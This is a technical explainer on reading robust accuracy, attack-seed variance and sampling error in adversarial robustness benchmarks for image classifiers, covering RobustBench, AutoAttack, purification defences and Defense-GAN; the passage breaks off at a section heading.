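# How to read accuracy, variance and timing figures in adversarial robustness and input-reconstruction benchmarks

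## What a robust accuracy figure measures and what can change it

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a label such as "dog" or "truck". An ordinary classifier has almost no adversarial robustness. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a network that correctly labelled 95.81% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Under a common attack that changes each photograph very little, the network's accuracy fell to 0.04%, or four of the 10,000 test images.

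Researchers have developed two main kinds of defence against adversarial attacks. Adversarial training feeds attacked images to the network while it learns. Purification leaves the network unchanged and rebuilds each incoming image with a generative model, in the hope of removing the attack. Researchers usually summarise a defence with one number, robust accuracy, and readers rank defences by it. Robust accuracy has an exact definition, but nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size. Published figures are therefore estimates, which depend on the attack, the images and, to some extent, chance.

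### The definition, and why a measurement is only an upper bound

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Testing robustness to such inputs requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, a numerical limit on how much, and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

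For images the usual rule limits each pixel value separately. The limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and on CIFAR-10 the convention is 8/255: on the scale from 0 to 255 that image files use, no red, green or blue value may move by more than 8 steps. With the budget fixed, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,h(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\,\big]$$

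Here h is the whole system under test, x_i is an image, y_i is its correct label, and Δ is the set of changes the threat model allows. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so an image scores 0 if even one change in Δ makes h misclassify it.

Robust accuracy is a much harder standard than ordinary testing. Random trials estimate how often a system fails, but an attacker only needs to know whether it can fail. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random draws. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

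No one can test every allowed change to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and each can take up to 17 whole-number values within the budget, which gives up to about 10^3780 candidates. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method stays practical as the problem grows. Evaluators therefore run an attack, which searches for a change that makes the model misclassify the image, and count the images for which it finds none.

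The two possible outcomes of that search are not equally informative. If the attack finds a change that produces a wrong label, the image is settled. If it finds nothing, then either no such change exists or the search was too weak, and the evaluator counts the image as correct in both cases. The measured value is therefore the true robust accuracy plus the share of images whose adversarial examples the attack missed. It is an upper bound, and a better attack could lower it. (Certified accuracy, which rests on proofs, bounds the true value from below.)

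### How the attacks work

Most of these searches use the same machinery as training, in reverse. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the answer is wrong. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this in small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

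$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)$$

The attacker starts at a random point within the budget. In each round, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss L to find the direction in which changing each pixel value would raise the loss, then moves each value by a small amount α in that direction. The projection Π brings any value outside the budget back within it. The attack often runs for a few hundred rounds.

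Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD finds roughly the highest loss that any gradient-following method would find, though they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. The argument helps only if the model's gradients are a useful guide to high-loss inputs.

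A defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. It often happens by accident. A step that rounds pixel values has no usable gradient, a random step gives a different gradient every time, and a very long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode. PGD then fails to find the adversarial examples, and the result looks the same as robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradient masking. The paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, within the threat model that each defence's paper had set.

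They did it with adaptive attacks, that is, attacks designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Two of their tools recur in nearly every evaluation of purification:

- Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles a step that has no usable gradient. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but swaps the awkward step for a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. For a purifier the stand-in can be as crude as "output equals input", since a purifier is supposed to return nearly the image it received.
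- Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles randomness. The attacker computes the gradient for many random draws of the defence and follows the average.

Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. EOT with 20 draws multiplies the computation by 20.

### Three accuracies for a classifier behind a purifier

A purification defence consists of a purifier f, which rebuilds the image x, and a classifier g, which labels the reconstruction. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) writes this as y = g(f(x)). Authors report up to three accuracies for such a defence, which are easy to confuse because each is a percentage of correctly labelled reconstructions.

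Accuracy on reconstructed clean images involves no attacker at all. It shows what the rebuilding costs in everyday use.

In a blind attack, the attacker computes the perturbation against the classifier g alone, and the purifier then reconstructs the perturbed input before accuracy is measured. *Language Guided Adversarial Purification* (2023) calls this a "preprocessor blind" attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier but none of the purifier.

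Full-pipeline accuracy is measured by attacking g(f(x)) as a single system, purifier included. Only this figure tests the defence against an attacker who knows about it.

Collaert and colleagues measured all three on CIFAR-10. Their purifier has a deterministic version, trained to map PGD-attacked images back to clean ones, and a version that adds random noise. They compared it with DiffPure, an earlier method that adds noise to the image and then removes it step by step with a diffusion model. Their strongest attack was DiffHammer, an adaptive attack that searches for the random paths on which a purifier is vulnerable.

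| Purifier | Reconstructed clean images | Blind PGD attack | DiffHammer, through the whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowPure, deterministic | 96.00% | 92.23% | 1.17% |
| FlowPure, with random noise | 89.60% | 88.81% | 43.12% |
| DiffPure | 89.99% | 89.10% | 40.64% |

Deterministic FlowPure is the most robust of the three defences under the blind attack. When the attack targets the whole pipeline, its robust accuracy is only 1.17%, or about six of the 512 images that Collaert and colleagues used for that test. The blind figures here therefore overstate FlowPure's robustness and also rank the defences in the wrong order. FlowPure also had an advantage in the blind test because its purifier was trained on the same attack.

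Collaert and colleagues nevertheless want evaluators to give the blind setting more weight. They argue that real attackers often have little access to the system beyond probing it, and that tests granting full knowledge make every purifier look hopeless. Carlini and colleagues had rejected this reasoning six years earlier, writing that a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret and that withstanding an attacker who is unaware of the defence is "an absolute bare-minimum". Their position seems stronger for anything described as robustness. A blind figure can fairly measure performance against uninformed attackers, if it is labelled as such, but it doesn't show how well a defence works once the attacker learns of the purifier, which is possible with FlowPure because its code is public.

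Accuracy under an attack on the full pipeline is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. GDMP, another diffusion-based purifier in the same comparison, kept 73.23% accuracy under BPDA and 33.78% under DiffHammer. Both attacks target the whole pipeline, but BPDA uses rougher gradients. The BPDA result alone would make GDMP look more than twice as robust as it was under DiffHammer.

### Four sources of spread

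Suppose that the threat model and the attack are settled. The figure could still have come out differently by chance, for four reasons.

1. The test set is finite. Another 512 images of the same kind would have contained a few more hard ones, or a few fewer. This is sampling error.
2. The attack has random parts, such as the starting point of PGD, so it may break an image on one run and miss it on the next. The resulting spread is attack-seed variance.
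3. The defence may be random too. A diffusion purifier rebuilds the same image a little differently each time, and the label can change with it. Authors either average over runs or, more strictly, count an image only if the answer is correct on all N runs (worst-case-of-N accuracy).
4. Training begins from random weights and takes the data in random order. Retraining with a new seed gives a different network with a robust accuracy of its own, and the spread between such networks is training-seed variance.

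When authors say that they repeated a run, they usually mean that they evaluated the same trained model again on the same images. These repeats can show the randomness of the attack and of the defence, but because the images and weights stay the same, they cannot show sampling error or training-seed variance. Estimating sampling error requires new images or the formula below, and measuring training-seed variance requires retraining.

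Rerunning a strong attack on a deterministic network barely changes the measured robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and their co-authors reran AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks they use for the RobustBench leaderboard, with four seeds on each of four models. The largest standard deviation was 0.018 percentage points, less than two images in 10,000. This is good evidence that the attack behaves consistently, but it can still miss the same adversarial examples every time.

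With randomised purifiers, the randomness also weakens the attack. Liu and Wei measured 71.9% accuracy for a diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10 under plain PGD, with a spread of only ±0.2 points. Under EOT, accuracy fell to 59.3%. When they then fixed the purifier's random draws, so that the attacker worked against the exact version that would later rebuild the image, accuracy dropped to 23.7%, 48 points below the PGD figure. The ±0.2 spread accurately described how closely the reruns agreed, but not how far accuracy could fall when the evaluation changed.

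Whether 23.7% is the right figure to quote depends on the threat model. Liu and Wei regard it as the genuine part of the robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking. But an attacker who can predict the random draws is stronger than most threat models allow. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) gives the attacker every parameter of the defence but not the state of its random number generator, and Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may keep fresh randomness secret. Under those rules the true robust accuracy is at most 59.3%, but these measurements do not show how far below that it is.

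### The size of the sampling error

Nobody has to repeat anything to estimate the sampling error. On a single run each image is either right or wrong, so the score behaves like the share of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a share. He wrote for people who evaluate language models, but the statistics are the same:

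$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured value to 1.96 above it.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reports a robust accuracy of 46.84% for DiffPure, using PGD with EOT on 512 images. With p ≈ 0.47 and n = 512, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) is about 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 42.5% to 51.2%. The same score on all 10,000 test images would have a standard error of 0.5 points and an interval from about 45.9% to 47.8%.

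Lee and Kim report a result of 46.84 ± 1.44%, where ±1.44 is the standard deviation over five runs on one fixed subset of 512 images. This differs from the uncertainty just described because it includes the randomness of the attack and of the purifier but leaves out the choice of images. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls the first source of variation prediction noise and the second data noise. Their variances add up to the total variance, and no number of reruns on a fixed set of questions can show the data noise. A reader interested only in those 512 images could ignore data noise, but few readers are.

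The published numbers even allow a rough split. If the outcomes for different images vary independently from run to run, a scatter of 1.44 points accounts for a little over 40% of the variance in the formula. The choice of images accounts for the rest, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.7 points. Averaging five runs shrinks the run-to-run part, so the uncertainty of the average is nearer 1.8 points than 2.2. Further reruns could bring it down to 1.7 and no lower. (Five runs are few for estimating a scatter, so these values are approximate.)

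Evaluators use 512 images because the attacks require so much computation. Lee and Kim took 200 PGD steps per image and averaged over 20 random draws at each step, so each small image required 4,000 gradient computations through the purifier or a shortened copy of it. *NADD* (2026) evaluates a newer diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10 with the same 200 steps and 20 draws, and it also reports robust accuracy on a fixed random subset of 512 images to limit computation. Collaert and colleagues also drew 512 images for their full-pipeline tests. Because the subset was small, they reported the mean and standard deviation of three runs, but this helps only if each run draws new images.

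### Comparing two models image by image

In the table above, FlowPure with random noise leads DiffPure by 43.12% to 40.64% through the whole pipeline, a gap of about 2.5 points. For two independent measurements the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

which for these scores on 512 images comes to as much as 3.1 points. On that reckoning the gap could easily be chance.

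The reckoning is too pessimistic if both models faced the same images. Wang compares it to exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's paper and another 60% on last year's, perhaps last year's was easier; if both sat the same paper, that explanation is gone. In the same way, an unlucky draw of hard images pulls both models down together and leaves much of the gap between them untouched. Miller puts this into the variance of the difference:

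$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{A}-\bar{B}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}$$

When the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same images, the covariance is positive and reduces the standard error of the difference in accuracy. To account for this in a paired test, the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each image, which gives −1, 0 or 1, and computes the standard error of the mean of those differences.

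Suppose model A is right on 241 of 512 attacked images and model B on 261, so B leads by 3.9 points. If the two accuracies are treated as independent measurements, the difference has a standard error of 3.1 points and a 95% interval from about −2 to +10, so the lead could easily be due to chance. But suppose the image-level results show that both models get 221 images right, only A gets another 20 right, and only B gets another 40 right. The paired standard error is then 1.5 points, the interval runs from about 1 to 7, and B's lead is unlikely to be luck. How much pairing reduces the standard error depends on how often the models agree. If A alone were right on 90 images and B alone on 110, with the same totals, the paired standard error would be 2.8 points and the lead would again be uncertain.

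Two headline percentages are not enough for a paired test. The evaluator needs the result for each image or, for a randomised defence, the average over several runs on each image, so authors who want others to be able to compare defences have to publish those results. The test also has a limit specific to adversarial evaluation, because both models are tested on the same images but the attacker computes new perturbations for each model. Pairing removes the chance effect of which images were sampled, but not the effect of an attack that works well on one model and is hindered by masked gradients on the other. In that case, the test can show a clearly significant difference that reflects only how well the attack suited each model.

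## RobustBench: a leaderboard with one fixed attack protocol

Robust accuracy figures are hard to compare when they come from different attacks, budgets or test images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that researchers at Tübingen, Princeton and EPFL launched in 2020, removes most of these differences. Authors submit a trained network, and the maintainers attack it with the same method, images and budget as every other entry.

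The main board uses all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and lets the attack change each pixel value by at most 8/255, the usual limit. Researchers call this per-pixel limit an ℓ∞ budget. It is also 8/255 for CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. Attacking all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take too long, so Croce and colleagues drew 5,000 at random and published the list. A separate CIFAR-10 board uses an ℓ2 budget, which limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squared changes).

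RobustBench entries do not all use exactly the same perturbation budget. In April 2026, seven of the 99 rows on its main CIFAR-10 board were marked as using a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255.

### Four attacks in sequence

The maintainers use AutoAttack. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) because plain PGD can badly overestimate robustness. They blamed PGD's fixed step size, which evaluators can easily choose badly, and its usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If the network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the computer may round the gradient to zero.

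Such confidence need not reflect robustness. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a large constant makes it more confident without changing a single label. Croce and Hein divided the scores of a published CIFAR-10 network, whose gradients were almost all zero, by a constant. This restored the gradients, and the same PGD attack then gave a much lower robust accuracy. The network's originally reported robust accuracy was 79.67%. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) lists it at 40.22% under AutoAttack.

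Croce and Hein's remedy for the second problem is a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\text{ratio loss} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

Here s_correct is the network's raw score for the correct class, s_wrong is its highest score for any wrong class, and s_first and s_third are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same constant scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. The loss is positive only when a wrong class outscores the correct one.

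AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. Auto-PGD (APGD) with cross-entropy takes 100 steps and adjusts the step size itself. It begins with large steps. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if progress has stalled, for example if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, and goes back to the best point so far.
2. Targeted APGD pushes the image towards nine wrong labels in turn, with 100 steps for each, using a targeted version of the ratio loss. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong label.
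3. FAB looks for the smallest change that carries the image into a wrong class, again with nine targets. It succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It alters random square patches of the image, keeps the alterations that help, and stops after 5,000 tries.

Each attack runs only on the images that all earlier attacks failed on. This saves computation, and an image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it.

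Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. Much of this improvement over the original evaluations probably comes from having nothing to tune, since an author testing a new defence has little reason to keep adjusting an attack that has failed. Croce and Hein still recommend AutoAttack only as a "minimal test" for new defences.

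### Which defences may enter

A fixed attack gives comparable figures only if it works about equally well on every model. Croce and colleagues therefore accept a model only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero. Otherwise the evaluator must fall back on gradient-free search, which is weaker, or on BPDA, which someone has to adapt to each model.
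- It always gives the same output for the same input. Randomness makes the gradient estimates noisy, and robust accuracy then needs a different definition.
- It doesn't solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that models that break these rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder, without becoming much more robust. In the project's README, they exempt defences with provable guarantees from this suspicion. They also concede that the rules may discourage research on the excluded designs, but they decided that reliable measurements mattered more than accepting every defence. They promise to relax the rules if a reliable standard test for the excluded designs appears.

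Most purification defences fail at least one condition. A diffusion purifier fails the second because it adds random noise to the image. A purifier that searches a generative model's outputs for the closest match to each image fails the third. The maintainers consider AutoAttack unreliable on such models, so an "AutoAttack accuracy" in a purification paper is not comparable with a leaderboard figure. EOT can help with the randomness, but Croce and colleagues warn that it may not be enough.

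Meeting all three conditions doesn't make a purifier robust either. The deterministic version of FlowPure seems to meet them, yet its paper reports only 1.17% accuracy under an attack on the whole pipeline.

### The reliability flag and the best known attack

AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of models that do satisfy the rules, so the maintainers flag an entry as potentially unreliable if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have run. Square Attack uses only the model's outputs and should succeed on few inputs where the gradient-based attacks failed. If it succeeds on more, the gradients were probably misleading.

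Croce and colleagues took the idea from a network whose paper had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and Square Attack alone accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. When they restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

The leaderboard has a separate column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack and any other evaluation the maintainers have recorded. They regard adaptive attacks as a complement to AutoAttack, because an attack designed for one defence cannot by definition be standardised.

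In April 2026 the two columns differed for 16 of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries. In 11 cases the authors had added one more general-purpose attack to AutoAttack, and the figure fell by 0.01 to 0.13 points. AutoAttack therefore seems to come close to what other strong attacks can find on ordinary adversarially trained networks. Four of the other five differences exceed 2 points. Three of those four entries, and one on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 board, add a component to a network already on the leaderboard, so readers can compare each entry with the original network.

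| Added component | Dataset | Original network, AutoAttack | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. A neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. Under AutoAttack, all four additions appear to raise robust accuracy by 1.0 to 4.7 points, but under a better-suited attack every modified network scores lower than the original. The better attack for MeanSparse was APGD with BPDA. For the neural ODE network, evaluators computed adversarial examples on the original network and reused them on the modified one.

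The flag was on for the neural ODE network but off for all three MeanSparse entries. On the first MeanSparse entry, Square Attack found at most about 20 images that the gradient-based attacks missed, but BPDA later broke at least 218 more. The absence of a flag therefore rules out only one symptom of gradient masking.

Identical figures in both columns may mean that other attacks failed to improve on AutoAttack, or that nobody submitted a better result. The network with the vanishing gradients shows 40.22% in both columns, although Liu and colleagues had lowered that figure to 39.83% in 2022.

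One entry, a small network, has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack. Its true robust accuracy on these test images must lie between the two figures, so AutoAttack overestimates it by at most 0.4 percentage points. The tradeoff is a low ordinary accuracy of 44.73%.

### Repeatability and sampling error

Croce and colleagues reran AutoAttack with four attack seeds, and the results barely changed. The table lists each model's spread across seeds next to the standard error due to the finite test set.

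| Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation over four attack seeds | Standard error from the choice of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 62.82% | 0.016 points | 0.48 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 78.80% | 0.000 points | 0.41 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 28.84% | 0.018 points | 0.45 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 25.31% | 0.010 points | 0.61 points |

On the first model, the sampling error is 30 times the attack-seed spread. As an estimate for new images of the same kind, the 62.82% figure has a 95% interval from about 61.9% to 63.8%. The ±0.016 in "62.82% ± 0.016" is the attack-seed spread, and reading it as the margin of error would make the figure seem accurate to within a few hundredths of a point.

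The attack-seed spread is so small because the four attacks are thorough. The model gets most images either wrong on every run or right on every run, and only a few borderline cases change. Neither error includes training-seed variance, since each entry is a single trained network.

Software can matter more than the attack seed. When Croce and colleagues added ImageNet, different versions of PyTorch and torchvision, the libraries that run the networks and prepare the images, changed the clean accuracy of the same model by up to 0.16 points, or eight of the 5,000 images. They suspected small differences in how the libraries resize pictures, and set the same versions for everyone. They did not expect the ranking to change. However, a later correction to the image preparation swapped the top two entries on a related board for corrupted ImageNet pictures, according to a copy of the project's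 notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. That board tests blur, noise and similar damage without an attacker.

### Gaps between the top entries

In April 2026, the top five entries on the CIFAR-10 board had best known robust accuracies of 73.71%, 73.10%, 71.59%, 71.07% and 70.69%. The first is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The second is the same network with MeanSparse added.

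When two networks are tested on the same images, the standard error of the gap between them, measured in images, is roughly the square root of the number of images on which they disagree. So a lead of k images is significant at the 95% level only if the networks disagree on fewer than about (k/1.96)² images.

- The leader is 61 images ahead of the runner-up, so the gap is significant if they disagree on fewer than about 970 of the 10,000. That is plausible for a network and a modified copy of it.
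- Fourth and fifth place are 38 images apart. These are separately trained networks with different architectures, and they would have to agree on more than 96% of the images.
- For a gap of 0.3 points the requirement rises to nearly 98%.

A gap of a few tenths of a point is therefore usually too small to show which of two independently trained networks is more robust. But the leader's 2.1-point advantage over third place is too large to be explained by the choice of images, however often the two networks disagree. The leaderboard gives only percentages, but the maintainers distribute many of the networks, so anyone with the computing power can rerun the attack and make the paired comparison.

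The choice of attack is a bigger concern at the top of the leaderboard, where ranking by the AutoAttack column alone gets two first places wrong. The leader is 0.61 points ahead of its MeanSparse copy on best known accuracy, but the copy would lead by 1.57 points under AutoAttack alone. On CIFAR-100, the original network leads MeanSparse by 42.66% to 42.25% on best known accuracy, but MeanSparse would lead by 44.78% to 42.67% under AutoAttack alone.

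### How much depends on the attack code

One group runs the same code on every model on the leaderboard. Figures collected from separate papers lack this consistency. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes three common faults in how researchers compare attacks: they use different models and measures of success, rely on rewritten attack code that nobody has checked against the original, and give some attacks far more computation than others.

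The size of these effects comes from their benchmark for attacks. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks. They allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, which is enough for about 1,000 ordinary PGD steps, and kept the best adversarial example it had found by then. For each attack they then drew a curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. The score compares that curve with the one obtained by taking the best result of any attack on each image:

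$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

Here ρ is the network's clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the combined attacks reduce accuracy to zero, and each A is the area under a curve up to ε₀. An attack that always matches the best result scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%. The final score is the average over the networks.

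Two implementations of the same attack could score very differently. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, the original APGD code scored 90.9% and the version in the widely used ART library scored 26%. By default, the ART version restarts the search five times, while the original starts once, and the restarts used up the allowance before the attack could try smaller budgets. With the per-pixel limit that most papers use, the original scored 97.5% and the ART version scored 77.5%.

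On ImageNet, the original code did badly, scoring 39.1% with the per-pixel limit, against 97% for the version in another library, AdvLib. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original uses cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib's version uses the ratio loss. They also found five programming errors in various attacks, some of which crash the program.

Not all of this is due to faulty code. Five restarts are a reasonable setting if the evaluator has enough compute, and the ART version would presumably score better without the cap. Readers also cannot convert the scores into robust accuracy at 8/255. But a weak attack makes a network look robust, so readers learn little from an attack's name unless the paper also gives the library, its version, the loss and the number of restarts.

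No single attack scored 100%, which Cinà and colleagues take as support for combining several, as AutoAttack does. It is less clear whether AutoAttack needs all four of its attacks. In their 2025 study *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues at the University of Cagliari switched them on one at a time. They used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to test three adversarially trained networks from RobustBench and one network that relies on gradient masking. The table gives the share of images on which the attacks succeeded at 8/255.

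| Attacks included | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Network with masked gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 65.6% |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 76.7% |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 76.7% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 86.3% |

On the three adversarially trained networks, FAB and Square Attack together added at most one image to those already misclassified. They also raised the average number of passes per image on the WideResNet from 1,440 to 6,683. Melis and colleagues conclude that the two attacks are not worth the extra computation for models that don't mask gradients.

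An evaluator doesn't know beforehand which models those are. On the fourth network, Square Attack succeeded on another 96 images, and RobustBench's reliability flag depends entirely on comparing Square Attack with the other attacks. Dropping it would save compute but also remove this warning of misleading gradients. The sample was also small. Finding no additional successes in 1,000 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, as large as some of the gaps that decide the ranking. Two APGD attacks are enough for a quick check during development, but a published figure should come from all four attacks.

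A differently designed attack can save computation without weakening the test. Liu and colleagues use the successes from early restarts to choose better starting points for later ones, and gradually stop attacking the images that look hardest to break. On each of 47 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, their attack gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by 0.1 points on average, with roughly a tenth of the forward passes. The difference is small but about six times the attack-seed spread.

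### Whether the budget is realistic

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even a simple detector can spot changes of that size. They tested this by attacking networks built without adversarial training. Their detector used a Fourier transform to measure the fine and coarse detail in each image, and a standard classifier used those measurements to label the image as altered or unaltered. An attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image and the detector missed the change.

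On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the undefended network on every image, but the detector caught every altered image. Two older attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, also fooled the network every time, and the detector missed 53% of DeepFool's images and 43% of Carlini–Wagner's. AutoAttack was easier to detect at higher resolution. The detector missed 11% of its images on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 pixels across, and 4% at 64 pixels. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that scores on small images may not carry over to practical applications, and that such a severe benchmark could hold back useful defences.

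The detection results are convincing, but they are less specific to AutoAttack than the title suggests, since plain PGD did no better against the same detector. Both attacks use the budget freely because the test doesn't reward smaller changes, whereas DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest change that works. An easily detected adversarial example at 8/255 doesn't show that the attacker needed so large a change.

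The detector also does not make the network safe. None of the attacks in the experiment took the detector into account, and an attacker who knows about it can search for a change that fools both it and the network. Even without such an adaptive attack, about half the images got past the detector when they were altered with DeepFool instead of AutoAttack. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered images, the detector's reported score implies that it also rejected about 8% of the clean ones.

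Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes "necessary but not sufficient", and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment. The established budgets are small enough that the correct label should stay the same, so a network that changes its answer has made a mistake, whether or not anyone would attack it that way. This is a good reason to use the budget as a minimum requirement and to compare models, but it doesn't justify treating 73.71% as the share of attacks that a deployed system would withstand.

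The more reasonable part of the objection is that a single budget is arbitrary, and readers cannot infer a network's accuracy at 2/255 from its accuracy at 8/255. Curves like those in AttackBench would solve this, because readers who consider 8/255 too large could look up robust accuracy at a budget that suits their application.

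## Defense-GAN: high accuracy on reconstructed digits, then a stronger attack

RobustBench excludes Defense-GAN because it solves an optimisation problem for each image. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) reported accuracies of up to 98.9% on attacked images of handwritten digits. In 2019 a stronger attack reduced the figure to 3%. The two results also differ in the attacker's budget and the defence's settings, so the stronger attack may not account for all of the fall.

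### Rebuilding an image by search

Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a latent code z, a short list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones, which pushes G towards realistic output. Samangouei and colleagues trained theirs on clean images only. They expected a clean test image to lie close to something G can produce, and an adversarial perturbation to move the image away from that set. The defence therefore replaces each incoming image x with the closest image that G can generate:

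$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

The classifier labels G(z\*) and never receives x. No formula gives z\*, so the defence searches for it. Each search starts from a random z, computes how the squared distance changes with z, takes a small step that reduces the distance, and repeats this L times. A single search can get stuck far from the best match, so the defence runs R searches from different random starts and keeps the closest reconstruction. The paper's usual setting was L = 200 and R = 10, or 2,000 gradient steps per image.

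Defense-GAN-Orig trains the classifier on the original training images, and Defense-GAN-Rec trains it on the generator's reconstructions of them. With a perfect generator, the two variants would be equivalent. They performed almost equally well on digits, but on pictures of clothing, Rec labelled 91.5% of reconstructed clean images correctly and Orig 83.7%, both with the usual setting.

Samangouei and colleagues considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

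- A black-box attacker knows the parameters of neither the classifier nor the defence. The attacker trains a substitute network on 150 images plus synthetic ones, using labels obtained by querying the target, then attacks the substitute and hopes that the same perturbations work on the target.
- A white-box attacker knows every parameter of the classifier and the defence.
- The strongest attacker also knows the random starting points of the search.

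In their main white-box tests they gave the attacker the starting points, and they noticed that this made little difference.

### What the original tests measured

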